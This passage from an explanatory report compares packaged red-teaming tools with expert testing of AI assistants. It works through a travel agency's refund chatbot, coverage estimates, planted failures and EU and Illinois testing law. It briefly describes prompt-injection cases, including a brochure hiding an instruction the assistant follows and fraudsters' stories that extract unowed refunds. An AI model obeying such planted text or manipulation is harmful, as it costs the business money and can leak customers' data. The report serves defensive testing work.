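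Neither approach accounts for severity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a failure too rare to show up in any feasible sample could still do enormous damage, and that sampling cannot limit the expected harm if the possible harm is unlimited. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The agency can at least limit the harm directly by keeping the refund limit at 200 euros and not letting the assistant see passport numbers.

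### Comparing two searches of the same product

If a tool and a group of people test the same assistant separately, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate of coverage. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the tool finds 40 failures and the people find 15, and that ten appear on both lists. The tool found ten of the people's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the failures, then 40 is two thirds of the total:

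40 × 15 / 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 45 different failures, so about 15 remain to be found. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the small overlap. If two of the ten matches were actually different failures that looked alike, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 75.

The calculation assumes that a failure's chance of being on one list is unrelated to its chance of being on the other, which is rarely true. Suppose an assistant has 100 failures, 50 in the chat and 50 in the documents, and each side finds 50 of them.

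| Where each side looks | Tool finds | People find | Expected overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are better at the chat | 40 chat, 10 documents | 40 chat, 10 documents | 34 | 74 |
| The tool is better at the chat, the people at the documents | 40 chat, 10 documents | 10 chat, 40 documents | 16 | 156 |

When both sides have the same blind spots, they keep finding the same failures, and the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, neither side opens a brochure, so the failures in it don't affect the estimate at all. When their blind spots are opposite, they seldom find the same failures, and the estimate is too high.

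Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage the owner to launch. Two packaged tools with similar default attacks would therefore be a bad pair, as would a tool and a tester who has already read its report. A tool and the agency's own staff are more likely to each find what the other misses. Their estimate would probably be too high, which is a safer mistake, and their combined list would be longer.

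### Planting failures on purpose

The developer can also measure a test directly by adding known failures to a copy of the assistant and checking how many the tool finds. Software engineers call this error seeding. She might delete the rule about the 30-day deadline, let one customer's session read another's booking, or add a brochure with a hidden instruction that the assistant follows.

If the tool finds nine of 12 planted failures, its detection rate is 75%. But with only 12 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so the tool could be missing more than half of such failures or almost none. Finding 36 of 48 would narrow the interval to roughly 60% to 85%, but planting 48 different failures in one small assistant would be a lot of work.

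She can use the detection rate to estimate how many kinds of real failure remain. If the same run finds 20 kinds, and the tool is as good at finding real failures as planted ones, the total is about 20 / 0.75, or 27, so about 7 remain undiscovered. Using the two ends of the interval for the detection rate gives totals from 21 to 47.

That assumption is the weak point, because people plant failures they can think of and a packaged tool probably looks for the same ones. A detection rate of 75% may therefore overstate the share of real failures the tool finds. The planted failures will be more realistic if they copy real ones, from the agency or elsewhere, and if the colleague who plants them hasn't seen the tool's settings.

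The three planted failures that the tool missed may be more useful than the percentage. If they have nothing in common, the tool may need more attempts. If all three were in brochures, the tool isn't testing brochures properly, and a longer run won't help. Planting even one failure for each way into the system is worthwhile for finding such gaps, and it takes an afternoon.

### Questions to ask about a coverage claim

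A buyer can ask a vendor the following questions, and a developer can use them to check her own report. They don't require any statistics. A vendor who can't answer the first two hasn't measured coverage.

1. **What is it a percentage of, and who drew up the list?** For the agency, a good answer names the refund rules and the brochures. "The OWASP Top 10" is a clear answer too, but it doesn't show that either was part of the test.
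2. **Does "covered" mean that the tool tried it, or that the tool found a failure?** Ask for the number of attempts and of confirmed failures for every item, and for a list of the items with no attempts.
3. **How many of the attempts were really different?** Three hundred rewordings of one story deserve much less confidence than 300 stories.
4. **Where did the test inputs come from?** Inputs that resemble customers' messages can support a claim about how often something happens. Inputs from an attacking model can show that a failure is possible, or that one particular attacker didn't manage to cause it.
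5. **What would the result be with a broader or narrower idea of a "kind" of failure?** If the vendor estimates how many kinds remain, the estimate should come with its grouping rule and at least one alternative.
6. **Has the tool ever missed a failure that somebody knew was there?** A vendor who has planted failures should be able to say which ones the tool missed. One who reports that it missed none has probably planted easy ones.
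7. **Which version did the test cover?** A change to the rented model, the instructions or the documents can bring in failures that no earlier test could have found.
8. **What is the worst thing that could happen in the part that nobody tested?** At 99% coverage, the remaining 1% could be the function that pays out money.

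## When a tool is enough and when an expert is needed

A company that cancels its expert test and relies on a packaged tool is assuming four things:

1. The tool finds the failures that matter for this product.
2. Its verdicts are sound enough to act on.
3. The person running it sets the right goals and repairs what it finds.
4. The people who rely on the result have good reason to accept it.

If all four are true, an expert test would add little for its price. If one is false, the others can't make up for it. For example, a perfect judge doesn't help with a brochure the tool never opened, and a thorough test by a company's own staff may not persuade a regulator. To justify giving a tool to developers who would otherwise test nothing, it only has to be better than no test.

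A clean report can't show that the tool finds the failures that matter, so a company needs other evidence, such as whether the tool finds deliberately planted failures, what users complain about, or what an expert finds in a similar product. The more harm a missed failure could do, the more evidence the company needs, so the same evidence can justify relying on the tool for one product but not for another.

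### A staff handbook bot and the travel assistant

Suppose a company with 60 employees has a bot that answers questions about its staff handbook. Only employees can use it, it reads only the handbook, and it can't change any records. Its most likely failure is a wrong or incomplete answer, which routine tests are good at finding.

IMDA recommends splitting a long answer into separate claims and comparing them with a reference answer. Suppose a complete answer about parental leave needs five claims, and the bot gives four correctly but omits the deadline for giving notice. The answer is accurate but only 80% complete, and an employee who relied on it could lose her leave. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, which the personnel manager could probably write and check in a few days. She should add some questions the handbook doesn't cover, to see whether the bot declines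 to answer.

The four assumptions are reasonable here. A professional attacker would find little to attack, the personnel manager knows the right answers, and employees can ask her when a reply looks odd. This would change if the bot could also search personnel files, because a curious colleague might then get it to reveal somebody's salary.

The travel agency's assistant is a harder case because strangers can use it and it pays out money. A tool can test most of what matters if the developer writes down the refund rules, connects the brochures to the tool, and uses the payment records to check whether an attack worked. The weakest assumption is that she will choose the right goals and fix the problems it finds, since nobody checks her work.

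The agency can reduce how much depends on her. The 200-euro limit applies to each refund, so a fraudster whose story works 50 times in one night could take 10,000 euros. If the payment system also stops automatic refunds once they reach 1,000 euros in a day, the agency can lose no more than that per day, whatever story the fraudster uses. That is far less than the cheapest expert engagement in Aona AI's estimate. With this daily limit, the tool is enough for refunds. It isn't enough if the assistant can open bookings that contain passport numbers, because a daily limit can't undo a leak. The agency should remove that access or pay a specialist to test it.

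Changi Airport in Singapore has a similar public chatbot, AskMax, that answers travellers' questions. Prism Eval, a specialist testing firm, attacked it with software that kept rewriting its attacks in response to the chatbot's replies. The airport and the firm first agreed on six categories of harm, including misinformation and hate. IMDA describes the method but gives no results or comparison with human testers. Specialists ran the tool, so the case supports automating their work but doesn't show that the airport could have done without them.

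### A mental-health service and a frontier model

Suppose a start-up offers a chatbot to people with depression or anxiety. Its developer can't reliably tell which replies are dangerous, so clinicians need to set the goals before any tool can be useful. Results from Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that judging the replies may be less of a problem once clinicians have chosen what to score.

The pass mark also has to be different. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of replies to be safe. That may be reasonable for an ordinary government chatbot. But if the mental-health service answered 1,000 messages a month from people at risk of suicide, a 5% failure rate would mean 50 unsafe replies. For self-harm, IMDA therefore recommends a threshold of zero failures on a benchmark. It acknowledges that an application that meets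 this threshold may still fail in unusual cases.

So the service needs clinicians to review difficult conversations, and a procedure for getting a person in danger to human help. IMDA advises using automated judges to supplement expert judgement, not replace it, especially when the stakes are high. Unlike an employee who can check the handbook, a person in crisis also has little means of protecting themselves, and is unlikely to read a test report before deciding whether to trust a reply.

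The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, may employ excellent red teamers and have an attacker as strong as GPT-Red, so skill is less of an obstacle than in the other three cases. But outsiders have less reason to accept the developer's judgment of the model's safety, because the developer earns money from releasing the model and much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to take it.

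*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that a conflict of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team may recommend it but often lacks the power to enforce it. Hiring more in-house experts doesn't remove the internal team's conflict, because they would have the same employer. The paper also cites a survey of people working at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, in which 98% at least somewhat agreed that such companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

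Outside assessors may also have knowledge that the developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they can be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, but that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. That shortage is a good reason to give the assessors better automated tools, but not to let developers assess themselves. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, reports the view that independent evaluators may be necessary for the riskiest systems and that developers' own assessments are useful material for them.

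### How a test can leave a company worse off

The false-assurance objection is that using a tool can be worse than not testing at all, even if every result in its report is correct. Suppose that 20% of the tool's attacks on the travel assistant get a refund that isn't owed, and so do 20% of the stories that real fraudsters would use. The developer keeps changing the assistant's instructions and rerunning the same attacks until none of them works. The dashboard now shows hundreds of passed tests. But her changes mostly address the wording of the tool's attacks, so the fraudsters' stories still work 15% of the time.

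The agency fixed real faults, and the assistant is safer than before. But after seeing the dashboard, the owner raises the refund limit from 200 to 2,000 euros. A fraudster's average gain per attempt rises from 40 euros (20% of 200) to 300 euros (15% of 2,000), more than seven times as much.

These numbers are invented, but evidence supports parts of the mechanism. It includes the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke and the defects that the coffee assistant's automatic check missed. The last step, an owner taking more risk because of a clean report, is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for packaged tools.

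In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined whether red teaming was "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. The researchers reviewed six earlier exercises, on systems such as GPT-4 and Claude, and 104 research papers. They found no standards for what companies should disclose about their red teaming. Some testers with little time kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision against release.

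That last fact is weak evidence of theatre, because a developer can also respond to a problem by fixing it. The researchers often couldn't tell whether companies had done so, since the companies disclosed too little about their fixes. They also found that in every case red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They criticised presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk, and wanted companies to use it alongside other evaluations. The six exercises relied largely on people and are now dated, so they reveal little about how often today's packaged tools mislead their users. A year later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* still found the field too narrowly focused on technical weaknesses in models.

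### Held-back tests and stated limits

A company can prevent much of the false assurance cheaply. The travel agency could ask a colleague to write 30 refund stories and keep them from the developer until she thinks the assistant is ready. If the assistant resists all the tool's attacks but pays out on five of the 30 stories, her fixes have been too narrow, and the colleague will need to write new stories to test the next version.

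Model developers have a similar problem on a larger scale. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists ways to keep test data out of training, including separate training and test sets and "canary strings", which are distinctive text placed in test files so that developers can recognise and exclude those files. IMDA adds that organisations should choose their pass marks before testing, so that they can't lower them after a disappointing result.

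The agency's report should also state its limits, including any significant risks that the testers knowingly left out, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recommends. A general disclaimer is easy to ignore, so the report should connect each limit to a decision. "We did not test brochures" is useful, but "This test does not support raising the refund limit" is harder for the owner to misunderstand.

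Neither measure is complete. The colleague may have the same blind spots as the developer, and the owner may raise the limit anyway. But an owner can be overconfident without a test too, so the objection is a good reason for the agency to keep the refund limit separate from the test result, but not to stop testing. The objection is much stronger for a company that would cancel an expert test because an automated tool showed no failures, since it would lose a better source of evidence.

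### Sharing the work between experts and tools

Most companies can bring in an expert occasionally rather than for every release. A specialist could spend two days with the travel agency's developer on the work that is hardest to automate: listing the ways into the system, writing a dozen precise policies, labelling some example replies and planting a few failures to check that the tool finds them. The developer would then use the tool to rerun the tests after every change.

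CREX, a start-up whose platform produces carbon-emissions reports for hotels, followed a version of this approach. According to IMDA, CREX didn't know where to begin. With guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, it listed the common uses of its product and what could go wrong in each. Its main concern was wrong emissions figures, but it also worried that someone might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions, or that the system might leak clients' data. CREX then designed its tests and safeguards around these risks. IMDA was one of the advisers and doesn't report how many failures were found or prevented, so this example shows how the work can be divided but not how well it turned out.

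The expert's goals will go out of date as the product and its users change. In a second arrangement, a person regularly audits a sample of the tool's verdicts. At the mental-health service, a clinician with five hours could read about 60 conversations at five minutes each. She might take 40 from the tests about self-harm and 20 from everything else, mostly ones the judge passed. She should choose them herself, at random within each group, because the developer might unconsciously pick the clearest cases. If she finds that the judge has passed dangerous replies, the service should stop relying on it for that subject until somebody has corrected and retested the rubric.

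The company also needs to decide in advance which events will require it to bring an expert back. IMDA's factors for judging risk, such as vulnerable users, connected systems and the amount of human oversight, are a good starting point. The table lists triggers based on some of these factors.

| Trigger | Example | Expert to call |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or data source | The travel assistant can now change bookings | A security tester who can examine the whole system |
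| Vulnerable users | A homework assistant opens to children under 13 | A child-safety specialist |
| An irreversible action, or a much higher limit | The assistant can cancel non-refundable flights without approval | A security tester, with the person who would bear the loss |
| Further training of the model | The start-up trains its chatbot on old support conversations, which may weaken its safeguards | A clinician, if repeated tests get worse |
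| An unexplained finding | A refund appears in the payment records with no request in the chat | An engineer who can trace what each part of the system did |

A trigger for expert review should be a fact that anyone can check, because a developer close to her launch date will be tempted to dismiss a change as unimportant. Somebody else in the company should be able to invoke it. Litmus has a simple trigger for serious failures, requiring investigation after even one piece of harmful specialised advice, whatever the overall score.

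If the company can't afford the expert, it can leave out the feature. The travel agency can have the assistant prepare each cancellation and an employee approve it, rather than let the assistant cancel flights on its own. This may take the employee a few minutes a day.

### Who has a legal duty to test

The EU's rules for the most capable models and Illinois's new law place testing duties on the companies that develop those models. The travel agency doesn't take on these duties merely by renting one. *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Systemic risks are those from the most advanced capabilities that could affect the EU market on a large scale. The article doesn't require an outside tester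 or human-written attacks, so a developer's automated test can count towards this duty if it is good enough to help identify and reduce systemic risks.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring outside evaluators "in addition to internal model evaluations", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and can reach its own conclusions. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance with the EU AI Act in other ways, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

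According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory to the Code can do without outside evaluators if it couldn't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts, or if its new model is at least as safe as one already accepted as a reference. To show that the new model is as safe, the developer has to compare the two models' benchmark scores, foresee no materially different route to harm, and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, if the developer knows it well and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. So an automated benchmark can help to excuse a developer from an expert evaluation, but only for a model that closely resembles a known one in risk.

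The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. These duties include testing against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers can assess their own compliance, so their evidence could include results from a packaged tool. A mental-health service that counts as a medical device must also satisfy medical-device law, which can require an outside assessment.

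Illinois has the strictest rule on independence. Its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York have similar laws for large developers but don't require such an audit. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

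Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. However, the auditor doesn't have to attack the model. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risks, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must also report how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the Act sets no minimum. A developer could therefore run many of its own tests with automated tools and give the results to the auditor. It couldn't submit those results in place of the audit, and OpenAI couldn't hire Promptfoo as its auditor, because OpenAI owns Promptfoo.
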